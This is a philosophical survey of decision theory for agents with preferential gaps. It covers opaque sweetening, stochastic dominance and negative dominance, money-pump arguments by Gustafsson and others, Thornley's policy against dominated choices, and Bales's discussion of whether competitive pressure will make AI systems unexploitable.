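Statewise dominance often can't compare two options for an agent with preference gaps, because the options can lead to outcomes in the same state that the agent doesn't rank. Hare devised the standard example, known as opaque sweetening. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg (A) and which holds the album (B), and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. The agent takes one box without looking inside.

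| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B+ | A+ |

The agent has the same preferences as before, with a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album. Whether it has to take the right box depends on what the rule "don't choose what is dominated" means. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) compare two versions of this rule in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*.

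- **Stochastic dominance** compares chances. An agent must prefer G to G′ if, for every possible outcome, G gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Each box gives a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, and likewise for B. Only the right box gives any chance of something as good as A+ or B+, so the agent must prefer it.
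- **Statewise maximality** compares results state by state. If there is no state in which the agent prefers G's outcome to that of G′, it may decline to prefer G. On heads it doesn't prefer B+ to A, and on tails it doesn't prefer A+ to B. So it may take either box.

The two principles can't conflict if preferences are complete, because an outcome that isn't worse is then at least as good. If the left box were never worse, it would be at least as good in every state, so the right box couldn't give better chances.

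### Why the agent might be free to choose

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, imagines a donor who must deliver cash to either a meal programme for the homeless or an arts programme in a low-income school. Neither would be a better use of the money, and a small bonus on one side wouldn't change that. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and the donor could give him a lift.

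Schoenfield thinks the donor may still drive west. Her principle is that if you are certain neither option will bring about more value than the other, you don't have to choose either one in particular. She argues that we care about expected value only because it helps us get things of value when we are uncertain. A theory that demands a choice we know will bring no improvement has, in her words, an "expected-value fetish". She compares it to a doctor who insists on spinach over kale when neither is healthier. (Her argument is about the value of outcomes, but she notes that one can restate it for preferences.)

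In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend much the same permission as a natural extension of dominance reasoning. They call an option competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative, and they hold that choosing a competitive option is always permissible.

They also answer two of Hare's arguments for taking the right box. One is that the dollar counts in favour of the right box and nothing counts in favour of the left. Bales and colleagues reply that counting reasons item by item can lead to a badly wrong choice. In their example, a charity offers someone whose house has burned down a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. If it lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity adds a suit to each box. The right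 box gets a dollar however the coin lands. Both boxes give the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, so counting item by item favours the right box because of the dollar. But only the left box can contain a suit together with the casual voucher, which this person wants far more than any other combination.

This example shows that we can't count reasons separately when the items affect each other's value. But it isn't an objection to stochastic dominance, which doesn't favor the right box here because only the left box has a chance of the best combination. In the egg and album case, the dollar is an improvement whichever item comes with it.

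Hare's other argument uses a game with a single box, which holds either the egg or the album. The agent can take the box alone or the box and a dollar, and obviously should take the dollar. The chances are the same as in the two-box game, so if only chances matter, the agent should take the dollar there too. Bales and colleagues answer that the single-box choice is obvious because of ordinary dominance, since the dollar improves the outcome in every state. As evidence, they replace the coin with a die, so that one item is five times as likely as the other to be in a given box. Taking the dollar is just as obvious in the single-box game, but the two boxes no longer give equal chances of the egg, so the right-hand box no longer stochastically dominates the left.

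### A cycle and a chain of swaps

A supporter of the permission might argue that the agent would not prefer the contents of the right box if it knew how the coin had landed, so it seems free to lack that preference now. Francis and Gustafsson show that deferring to one's better-informed attitudes in this way can't be right in general. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. Someone who knew how the coin had landed would prefer the one that gave A+, but before the toss indifference is the right attitude.

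Another defence is that a gamble matters only for its results, so a state in which the agent prefers neither result should count as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson argue that this reasoning leads to something stronger than a permission. If some states favour G and all the others are neutral, the agent should prefer G. Bales and colleagues find a principle like this plausible too, though their argument doesn't rely on it. But it produces a cycle of preferences among three gambles on equally likely states:

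| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ beats G₂ because it is better in S₁ and the other two states are neutral. Likewise, G₂ beats G₃ because of S₂, and G₃ beats G₁ because of S₃. Yet all three gambles give the same one-in-three chances of A+, A and B. This cycle undermines the idea that unranked states are neutral, which was a main reason for accepting the permission. It doesn't refute statewise maximality itself, which never requires a preference.

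Francis and Gustafsson then argue directly that the agent must take the right box. They assume that weak preference is transitive and that an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any states in which both give the same outcome (the sure-thing principle). Let O be getting nothing, which is worse than either the egg or the album in every respect the agent cares about. The three states are again equally likely.

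| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | A | B | O |
| J₂ | O | B | A |
| J₃ | B | O | A |
| J₄ | B | A | O |

1. J₁ and J₂ differ only in whether the egg comes in S₁ or S₃, with nothing in the other. The states are equally likely and no unranked items are involved, so the agent should be indifferent.
2. J₂ and J₃ differ only in whether the album comes in S₂ or S₁, and J₃ and J₄ only in whether the egg comes in S₃ or S₂. The agent should be indifferent each time.
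3. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between J₁ and J₄. They agree in S₃, so by the sure-thing principle it is also indifferent between them when it ignores S₃. What remains is an even chance of the egg or the album, with the items in opposite states.
4. So the agent is indifferent between the left box and a box that holds the album on heads and the egg on tails. The right box is better than that second box by a dollar in both states. By transitivity, the agent prefers the right box to the left.

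The argument also assumes, in steps 1 and 2, that the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely states brings the better of two ranked outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson admit that this may look like assuming most of what they want to prove. They reply that the objection to stochastic dominance was about gambles between unranked outcomes, and that rejecting it even for ranked ones would mean giving up almost all reasoning about chances. Their reply seems right. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends stochastic dominance when some outcomes are not comparable.

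### What the permission costs

Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys what Doody calls the Never Worse Principle. According to this principle, an agent never has to prefer an alternative to an option that is never worse. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, illustrates the conflict with two buttons, each of which moves a prize from one side of a fair coin to the other:

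| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push neither | B | A |
| Push only the first | A and B | Nothing |
| Push both | A | B |

Pushing the first button moves A from tails to heads, and pushing the second moves B from heads to tails. If the prizes don't affect each other's value, each move gains on one side exactly what it loses on the other, so the agent should be indifferent to it. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing both. Adding $20 to whatever the agent wins by pushing both makes that option better, so by transitivity the agent must now prefer it to pushing neither. But pushing neither is never worse, however the coin lands, so according to the Never Worse Principle the agent doesn't have to prefer pushing both with the $20. An agent that lacks this preference but is still indifferent to each move has intransitive preferences. Doody considers the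 money pump against such preferences more serious than the one against preference gaps.

The permission also gives odd results for bets that don't mix different goods. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and is neutral about risk. She has no settled rate for trading one against the other. Suppose a coin toss settles both of these bets:

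| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick bet | Lose 4 matchsticks | Win 4 matchsticks |
| Marble bet | Lose 2 marbles | Win 4 marbles |

On average, the matchstick bet wins nothing and the marble bet wins one marble, so Mira should prefer the marble bet. But if she switches from the matchstick bet to the marble bet, she ends up with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks on tails. If she has a gap between the two bets' outcomes on heads and also on tails, statewise maximality permits her to take the matchstick bet.

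Hare developed the permissive view into a full theory, deferentialism, but ended up leaning against it. Deferentialism lets an agent use a different utility function in each state, as in the earlier example with v₁ for heads and v₂ for tails. Lederman points out that if Mira will accept no trade-offs between marbles and matchsticks, deferentialism lets her refuse an excellent bet that involves no marbles, a fair coin toss that wins 100 matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. Because she is uncertain what marbles are worth, she can weight each matchstick at 0.001 on heads, so the win counts as 0.1, and at 0.999 on tails, so the loss counts as 0.999.

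Repeating the charity case also causes trouble for the permission to drive west. Suppose the donor faces the choice in two towns, where chance has placed the offices independently, and cares only about the totals. There is a 50% chance that driving west twice funds one programme of each kind, in which case driving east twice would have done the same and also given two travellers lifts. Otherwise, one plan funds two meal programmes and the other funds two arts programmes, which the donor may be unable to rank. So driving west twice is never better than driving east twice and has a 50% chance of being worse, although Schoenfield's principle permits each drive on its own. The donor could avoid this by judging the two drives together, but only if they knew the second was coming.

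### Which side independence takes

The agent's two utility functions from earlier are v₁, which puts the egg two dollars above the album, and v₂, which does the reverse. Their expected utilities for the boxes are:

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 | ½·0 + ½·2 = 1 |
| Right box | ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 | ½·3 + ½·1 = 2 |

Both functions favour the right box, as does every function that respects the agent's preference for an extra dollar. For any such u, the difference between the boxes is

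Eu(right) − Eu(left) = ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)],

and both brackets are positive. So if a set of utility functions represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, as in the Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem, the agent prefers the right box. Schoenfield does the same calculation for the two charities, and concludes that we should reject any decision theory that requires an option whenever all the functions favour it.

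The result follows from independence and transitivity alone. Since A+ ≻ A, independence gives ½A+ + ½B ≻ ½A + ½B. Since B+ ≻ B, it also gives ½A+ + ½B+ ≻ ½A+ + ½B. By transitivity, the agent prefers the right box's lottery to the left's. This derivation treats a gamble as only a list of outcomes and probabilities, so which side of the coin brings which item doesn't matter. An agent that doesn't prefer the right box must either care about more than the outcomes and their probabilities or violate one of the two axioms.

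A set of utility functions can also require the right box when the odds are uneven. Let p be the chance that the egg is in the right box. Under v₁, the right box is worth 1 + 2p and the left 2 − 2p. Under v₂, the right box is worth 3 − 2p and the left 2p. The agent therefore prefers the right box whenever p is between 25% and 75%, whereas stochastic dominance requires this only when p is exactly 50%. This partly answers the die example of Bales and colleagues. The agent has a gap between the boxes at odds of one in six, but the requirement still holds when the coin is slightly biased, and how far it extends depends on the width of the agent's gaps.

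This approach also has a drawback, as another of Doody's examples shows. Suppose one of the boxes contains an extra $20. The agent can pay $2.50 to be sure of getting that box, or roll a die for free and get that box unless it rolls a 1, in which case it gets the other box.

If the agent rolls a 2 or higher, it does better than if it had paid. If it rolls a 1, it ends up with the other item and no money, an outcome it doesn't rank against the item and $17.50 it would have had by paying. So rolling is never worse than paying and is better five times out of six. Yet if the agent values each dollar equally, whichever item comes with it, paying has higher expected utility under every utility function, because paying leaves it with $17.50 and rolling leaves it with $16.67 on average, while the chances of the egg and the album are even either way.

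Doody thinks that anyone who requires the agent to pay should explain why. One explanation is that an unlucky roll costs $17.50, and the swap of egg and album hides this loss. Because the items differ, the agent can't call the result worse, but the swap is equally likely to go either way, so it doesn't make up for the lost money. Stochastic dominance on its own doesn't require the agent to pay, because only rolling offers any chance of an item with the full $20.

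### Negative dominance

Francis and Gustafsson also describe someone choosing a pay package for a new job. The plain offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery offer is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery offer averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the plain offer. But they might not prefer it to either of the packages the coin could give them.

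That combination violates negative dominance, a principle introduced in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023). It requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another also prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second, even if the two outcomes occur in different states. The principle is weaker than statewise maximality, and it allows a preference for the right box in opaque sweetening because the agent prefers A+ to A, even though they occur on different sides of the coin.

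Lederman's case for negative dominance starts from someone who doesn't care about gambling for its own sake, so if they prefer a gamble, it must be because of what they could win. Suppose Mira has a preferential gap between what she has and each of two trades. One gives her four matchsticks for two marbles, and the other gives her four marbles for two matchsticks. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which trade she makes. It would be strange if she had no preference between what she has and either trade, but had to prefer letting a coin pick a trade for her.

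Independence forces exactly that preference on her. Write (x, y) for a gain of x matchsticks and y marbles.

1. Mira values each good linearly and is neutral about risk. She is therefore indifferent between (0, 0) and a coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and likewise for a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and an equal chance of all four.
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Both changes are improvements, so by independence she prefers the new lottery to (0, 0).
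3. The new lottery has two outcomes with four marbles, (−4, 4) and (0, 4). An even chance of these is worth the same to her as their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth the same as (4, −2).
4. By independence, she is indifferent between the new lottery and a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she prefers the Hard Game to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes.

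Lederman proves that versions of the conflict also arise when the agent accepts some trade-offs between the goods, becomes less interested in each good as it gets more, or is averse to risk. These versions still require an agent that has gaps in both directions but can rank something in between. For example, Mira has a gap between (0, 0) and both (4, −2) and (−2, 4), but she prefers their average, (1, 1), to (0, 0).

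Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance, which they say exhibits an "overall-ranking fetish". Someone can prefer the plain job offer because it has higher average pay and more holiday on average, without having an overall ranking of the packages. This explanation is convincing when we can list what the agent cares about and average each item separately. It is less helpful in cases like the egg and the album, where the agent may have no such list.

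Lederman is undecided, and shows that one can instead keep negative dominance and give up independence. In the resulting theory, Mira values a gamble at its average only if she can rank all its prizes against one another. She must prefer a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) to what she has, but not the Hard Game, although both average (1, 1). The theory is consistent and includes stochastic dominance. But Lederman wants an explanation of why independence should fail here. The usual explanation is risk aversion, as in the Allais paradox, and Mira isn't risk-averse.

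Lederman thinks the conflict is only weak evidence that rational preferences have no gaps, because difficulties in ranking gambles may show little about how their outcomes compare. If neither trade is better for Mira than what she has, it is hard to see what reason she would have to form a preference.

Of these principles, stochastic dominance requires an agent with preferential gaps to give up the least. The agent sometimes has to prefer one gamble to another even though it is sure that it won't prefer what it gets to what the other gamble would have given it. But it can keep every gap between outcomes, and it can accept either independence or negative dominance.

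The choice between those two affects the scope of the complete class theorem. Earlier, a fair coin toss between options worth (3, 0) and (0, 3) ruled out choosing one worth (1, 1), because the toss had higher expected utility under both of the agent's utility functions. But the agent doesn't prefer either result of the toss to the option worth (1, 1). If it follows negative dominance, it doesn't prefer the toss either, and it can keep choosing (1, 1) even when it can randomise.

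## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

An agent can make a series of trades, never accepting anything it likes less than what it gives up, and still end up worse off than it could have been. Suppose an agent with a gap between the egg (A) and the album (B) swaps the egg for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar (A-). Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

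Money-pump arguments treat this kind of loss as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adds the condition that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, because a rational person can lose money to someone who knows more.

### The single-souring pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the simplest pump against gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. The agent starts with the egg and gets up to two offers:

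1. It can keep A, which ends the game, or swap it for B.
2. If it swapped, it can keep B or swap it for A-.

An agent with foresight uses backward induction, reasoning from the last offer back to the first. There it has a gap between B and A-, so it might take either. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and ending up with either B or A-. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, swapping doesn't look irrational, and neither does swapping again. If it swaps both times, it ends up with A- when it could have kept A.

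The pump works only because the gap survives the loss of a dollar. An indifferent agent would refuse the second swap.

But the agent need not lose the dollar. It can keep the egg at the start, or take the album and keep that. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and this one is non-forcing. He points out that it is also a poor way to make money, because the exploiter might end up trading an album for an egg.

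### Why cyclic preferences are easier to exploit

An agent with cyclic preferences, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, is in a worse position. In the best-known pump, the agent swaps A for C, C for B, and finally B for A-, a slightly worse version of A that it still prefers to B. This works if the agent treats each offer as though it were the last. An agent with foresight knows that if it swaps C for B, it will then swap B for A-. It prefers C to A-, so it stops at C and loses nothing.

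Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by asking for the payment at the start. The agent holds A and gets offers of A-, B and C in turn. Accepting any of them ends the game, and refusing them all leaves the agent with A.

1. At the last offer, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C. The agent prefers B to C, so it would take B.
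3. Refusing A- therefore means getting B. The agent prefers A- to B, so it takes A- straight away.

The agent pays for something it could have kept by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing because the agent could not have refused every offer without going against a preference. Gustafsson shows that if small changes in money don't disturb the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay over a million dollars.

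Backward induction often assumes that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which is questionable. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't need this assumption, because in their pump the rational response to each offer ends the game. They assume only that the agent is rational, and trusts itself to be, at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.

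### Gustafsson's argument against gaps

To show that gaps are irrational too, Gustafsson looks for a forcing pump against them. He builds it from these principles:

| Principle | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. |
| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to give up A for a choice between A- and B, knowing what is on offer, and then take A-. |
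| Rational decomposition | If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. |
| Decision-tree separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. |
| Future-choice independence | Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. |
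| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If a gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. |
| Preferential invulnerability | If certain preferences force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. |

He begins by arguing that an agent with a gap must refuse the first swap in the single-souring pump.

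1. Suppose the agent makes both swaps. The series is irrational, so if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the swaps must be irrational.
2. Swapping B for A- is not irrational. By decision-tree separability, only those two options matter at that point, and the agent has no preference between them.
3. So the irrational choice was giving up A.
4. By future-choice independence, giving up A is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the album.

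Regret seems to support this. An agent that has lost its dollar should regret giving up A. It has no reason to regret taking A- over the album, because it didn't like the album any better.

Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent should keep A whenever the alternative is a choice between A- and something it doesn't prefer to A-. The rule protects the agent from the single-souring pump but makes a forcing pump possible. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent holds A and gets four offers, and accepting any of them ends the game. A-- is the egg minus two dollars, and B- is the album minus a dollar.

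| Offer, in order | What happens if the agent refuses | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A- | It may end up with A-- | Accepts, as a precaution |
| A-- | It gets B | Might do either, because of the gap |
| B | It may end up with B- | Accepts, as a precaution |
| B- | It keeps A | Might do either, because of the gap |

An agent that reasons from the last row up pays a dollar at the first offer for an egg it could have kept. An exploiter who combined many of these pumps could get the agent to pay a large sum to be left alone.

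The symmetry principle matters here because the pump needs a preferential gap between the album and the egg minus a dollar, and another between the egg and the album minus a dollar. If only the first gap existed, the agent would be sure to keep the egg at the last offer. It could then safely refuse every offer and would no longer have a precautionary reason to pay.

### Which premise carries the weight

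Several of these principles are open to question. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample to rational decomposition from Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose an agent is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A- and A ≻ A- ≻ B. Swapping A for B is fine on the first ranking, and swapping B for A- is fine on the second. But both rankings put A above A-, so making both swaps is irrational even though neither is irrational on its own.

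Gustafsson replies that an agent who sees nothing wrong with the first swap must be ignoring the second offer. Rabinowicz suggests repairing the example by making the agent wrongly confident that it will keep the album. Gustafsson still objects that nobody makes a whole series of choices at once, so a ban on the series can guide an agent only if it rules out a particular choice in the series. The obvious one is the second swap, which completes the series.

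That reply seems right, but it depends mostly on decision-tree separability. If the second swap can be irrational because of what the agent gave up earlier, the agent can safely take the album and keep it. Rational decomposition then gives no reason to count the first swap as irrational, and the rule of precaution loses its support. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for precaution would fail without separability.

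Future-choice independence matters as well. Gustafsson once held that the first swap is irrational only if the agent later takes A-. He now finds it implausible that the rationality of a choice depends on what happens afterwards rather than on what the agent expects to happen.

The rule of precaution is much stricter than it looks. Suppose someone is thinking of swapping the egg for the album, and knows that they will later be offered the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. The rule makes this otherwise reasonable swap irrational, even if they are certain that they would turn the later offer down. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, but his argument makes no assumptions about what the agent believes, so the agent's certainty makes no difference. He argues that people who find the result odd are assuming that it would be irrational to depart from one's usual way of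 breaking ties, which contradicts separability. It may be simpler to conclude that one of the principles is wrong.

### Never choosing worse than what you turned down

Thornley proposes a policy that avoids the loss without filling any gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers something it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, it won't take A-, because it turned down A. It can still keep the egg or make the first swap.

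Thornley's policy also protects an agent from a money pump devised by the economist Peter Hammond, which the rule of precaution can't prevent. The agent first chooses between two menus, {A-, B} and {A, B-}. From either menu, it could then take a soured version of an option on the other. Under Thornley's policy, it takes B from the first menu or A from the second, so it never ends up with a soured option.

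In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that has refused B will not take B-, so it will keep A if it gets that far. It also will not take A-- after refusing A-. So it can turn down the early offers without risking a loss, and it ends up with the egg or the album at full value.

Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will get, and can use backward induction. Under these assumptions, the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. In the proof, an option is barred if the agent has already turned down something it strictly prefers to that option.

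1. An agent with foresight doesn't walk into a choice in which every option is barred. So at least one option, Y, is not.
2. Suppose the agent strictly prefers another available option, Z, to Y. If Z were barred, the agent would prefer some X that it had turned down to Z. By transitivity it would then prefer X to Y, and Y would be barred too, which it isn't. So Z is not barred.
3. The agent can therefore move from Y to anything it prefers without breaking the policy. With finitely many options, it eventually reaches one that the policy allows and to which it prefers nothing else on the menu.

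Without foresight, step 1 can fail. An agent might choose the album over the egg, lose the album in a fire, and then have to choose between A- and A--, both of which the policy bars. Thornley answers that such a loss comes from what the agent didn't know, so it doesn't reveal a fault in its preferences.

The policy as stated also has a small loophole, because it covers only options the agent has already turned down. Suppose the agent can take A- now or go on to a choice between A and B, and predicts that it would pick B. It has a preferential gap between A- and B, so it may take A-. This plan is dominated, but it doesn't break the policy, because the agent hadn't turned anything down before.

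Gustafsson's repair is a rule he calls precautionary backward induction. Roughly, an agent should not choose one course over another if the first could turn out worse but not better, considering every later choice that would not be irrational. Going on might give the agent A, which is better than A-, and can't give it anything worse than A-, so it should go on. With this rule added, the policy blocks all the pumps described here, but proving it safe in every possible series of offers requires a general theorem about choice rules.

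### Whether a lost option is a sunk cost

Gustafsson objects to making choices depend on past options in this way. Once the agent has the album, it can no longer get A. The lost egg is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket to a film that turns out to be dull, and only the remaining options should matter.

But sunk costs mislead people by making them act against their current preferences, as when someone who would rather go home stays to the end of a film because the ticket was expensive. The agent with the album doesn't prefer A-, so the policy doesn't override a preference. The agent needs some way to choose between the two, and remembering what it turned down seems no less reasonable than tossing a coin. By Gustafsson's own account, keeping the album isn't irrational, so an agent that always keeps it never makes an irrational choice at that point.

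Gustafsson considers a similar idea, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent sticks to a plan as long as it doesn't prefer to abandon it. He grants that an agent can do this without violating separability, but he objects to the claim that rationality requires it. Suppose the agent planned to refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump, and has reached the last one, B-. It originally had no preference between ending with A and ending with B-. Presumably it rejected B- because B was available and better, but B is now gone. So Gustafsson can't see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan and taking B-.

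The two sides are therefore discussing slightly different things. For Thornley, it is enough that the agent has the policy, even if rationality doesn't require it. Gustafsson can still say that giving up the egg was irrational, since taking A- afterwards would have been permissible. Yet in the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that follows the rule of precaution pays a dollar, while one that ignores the rule and follows Thornley's policy pays nothing. Gustafsson would take the lost dollar as evidence against gaps in the agent's preferences, but it could equally be evidence against the rule.

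Another way to resist the pump is to say that the agent cares about having been exploited, so that "A- when I could have had A" is a worse outcome than plain A-. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the better option is no longer available. Thornley's policy doesn't depend on this concern, because the agent can use its memory to decide what to do next without caring how it got what it has.

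The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's reasoning makes sense only for agents that can't remember their earlier choices. This slightly misstates separability, under which an agent can remember everything but its memory has no bearing on what it is rational to do. As Thornley notes, though, the argument about AI needs a different version of the principle, namely that advanced AI systems won't in fact be disposed to choose differently because of options they can no longer reach. A system that keeps a record of the options it has turned down could easily be a counterexample.

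### Why the other axioms are affected

Gustafsson's money-pump argument for completeness doesn't assume any of the other axioms of expected-utility theory. But his argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three.

The pump against cycles is an exception, since it works even if an agent has gaps elsewhere in their preferences. But as Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), ruling out cycles of strict preference does not establish transitivity. Suppose someone likes sweet coffee but can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. They prefer three lumps (A) to one (B), and are indifferent between two lumps (C) and either of the others. Their preferences, A ≻ B ~ C ~ A, are intransitive but contain no cycle of strict preferences.

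Gustafsson's solution is to sour the options until a cycle appears:

1. Make A slightly worse, so that A ≻ A- ≻ B. Since the person is indifferent between C and A, they should prefer C to A-.
2. Make C slightly worse, so that C ≻ C- ≻ A-. Since they are indifferent between B and C, they should prefer B to C-.
3. They now have B ≻ C- ≻ A- ≻ B, and the forcing pump against cycles applies.

If the person had gaps instead of indifference, the argument would stop at step 1, because souring A need not make them prefer C, so no cycle would form. Preferring A to B while having gaps between C and both of them also wouldn't violate transitivity. Preferring A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C does violate it, and Gustafsson rules that pattern out only because it violates completeness.

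An earlier argument by Gustafsson, from 2010, uses lotteries. Mongin explains that it replaces the three options with three lotteries and applies a dominance principle to them. For the coffee drinker, we can give each of three equally likely states a different cup and rotate the cups:

| | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | A | B | C |
| L₂ | B | C | A |
| L₃ | C | A | B |

L₁ is better than L₂ in S₁ and tied with it in the other states, so the person should prefer L₁ to L₂. By the same reasoning, they should prefer L₂ to L₃ because of S₃, and L₃ to L₁ because of S₂, which makes a cycle. But this reasoning fails if the outcomes in the other states are unranked instead of tied, because it would then treat those states as neutral. The three gambles in the last section showed that this produces a cycle even for the agent with the egg and the album, whose preferences are transitive.

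Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, draws much the same conclusion himself. His example is someone choosing between careers in law and as a clarinettist who doesn't want to judge that either is at least as good as the other. This person may have a preferential gap, or they may have complete but indeterminate preferences, so that they prefer one career, prefer the other or are indifferent, but it is indeterminate which. He argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits gaps, but works if rationality requires complete preferences and allows them to be indeterminate.

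Money-pump arguments for independence can also depend on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but doesn't prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. If its preferences are complete, it must weakly prefer the mixture with Y, and an exploiter can try to use that preference against it. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between the mixtures. Money pumps that assume completeness are therefore no argument against Lederman's theory of Mira's gambles, which keeps negative dominance by giving up independence.

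Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump for continuity, even when he assumes completeness. As Bales (2023) explains in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, it involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B than take any risk of C, however small, to get A. Given a 99.99% chance of A and a 0.01% chance of C, the agent will pay a penny to make A certain, and would still pay a penny if the risk were a million times smaller. That may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys protection from C.

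If the money pump for completeness fails, these money-pump arguments support little beyond acyclicity. This also affects Thornley's proof, because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive, which no money pump has established for agents with incomplete preferences.

### From irrationality to predictions about AI

Gustafsson says it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever face a money pump. Under preferential invulnerability, if a pump is possible, the agent's preferences are irrational in every situation. This seems reasonable in a theory of rationality, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet. Predictions about AI are different, because an agent that never receives the offers loses nothing and has no practical reason to change its preferences.

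Bales considers the argument for the prediction, which is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, that less competent systems will fall out of use, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales thinks this gives some reason to expect less exploitable systems, but not fully unexploitable ones.

Exploitable institutions survive under heavy competition. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob on a three-member board prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle. This exposes the board to a forcing money pump, yet boards vote this way, presumably because such pumps are rare or because voting has other advantages. A board that acted only on unanimous votes would have preferential gaps, which are harder to exploit than cycles.

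Bales also argues that immunity to money pumps is less valuable than it seems. To money-pump an AI system, someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit it, and control the goods involved. A person in that position could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these work just as well against an expected-utility maximiser.

Immunity to money pumps also has drawbacks. The effort spent revising a system's preferences could instead go into improving its understanding of financial markets, for example, which would protect it from more common kinds of loss. Calculating expected utilities exactly is also computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes very finely between states of the world, although approximations may be manageable.

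A further problem arises if an AI system is designing its own successor. Suppose the system has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and removes it by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A in place of C, the opposite of what the original wants. Filling a gap seems less harmful. If the original has a gap between the egg and the album and its successor prefers the album, the successor may pay a dollar to swap the egg for the album. The original has no preference between the egg and the album minus a dollar, so by its own preferences it has neither lost nor gained.

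Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. This leaves the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. But a simple policy protects an agent with incomplete preferences from the money pumps that target incompleteness, so even this weaker pressure may not give the agent a reason to complete its preferences.

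Bales disagrees with Thornley on that last point, though only in a note. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds for modelling how AI systems behave, as opposed to how they reach decisions. This distinction matters because Bales defines preferences as dispositions to choose. If an agent reliably picks the album over the egg, a model of its behaviour can treat the agent as preferring the album, however it makes the choice.

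But an agent that follows Thornley's policy may choose differently between the same two options depending on what it has already turned down. If it has given up the egg for the album, it will always refuse A-. If it has turned nothing down and someone offers it a choice between the album and A-, it might take A-. A model that gave it one complete ranking of the outcomes, regardless of its history, would get some of these choices wrong.

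## Choice rules that avoid dominated plans without completing preferences

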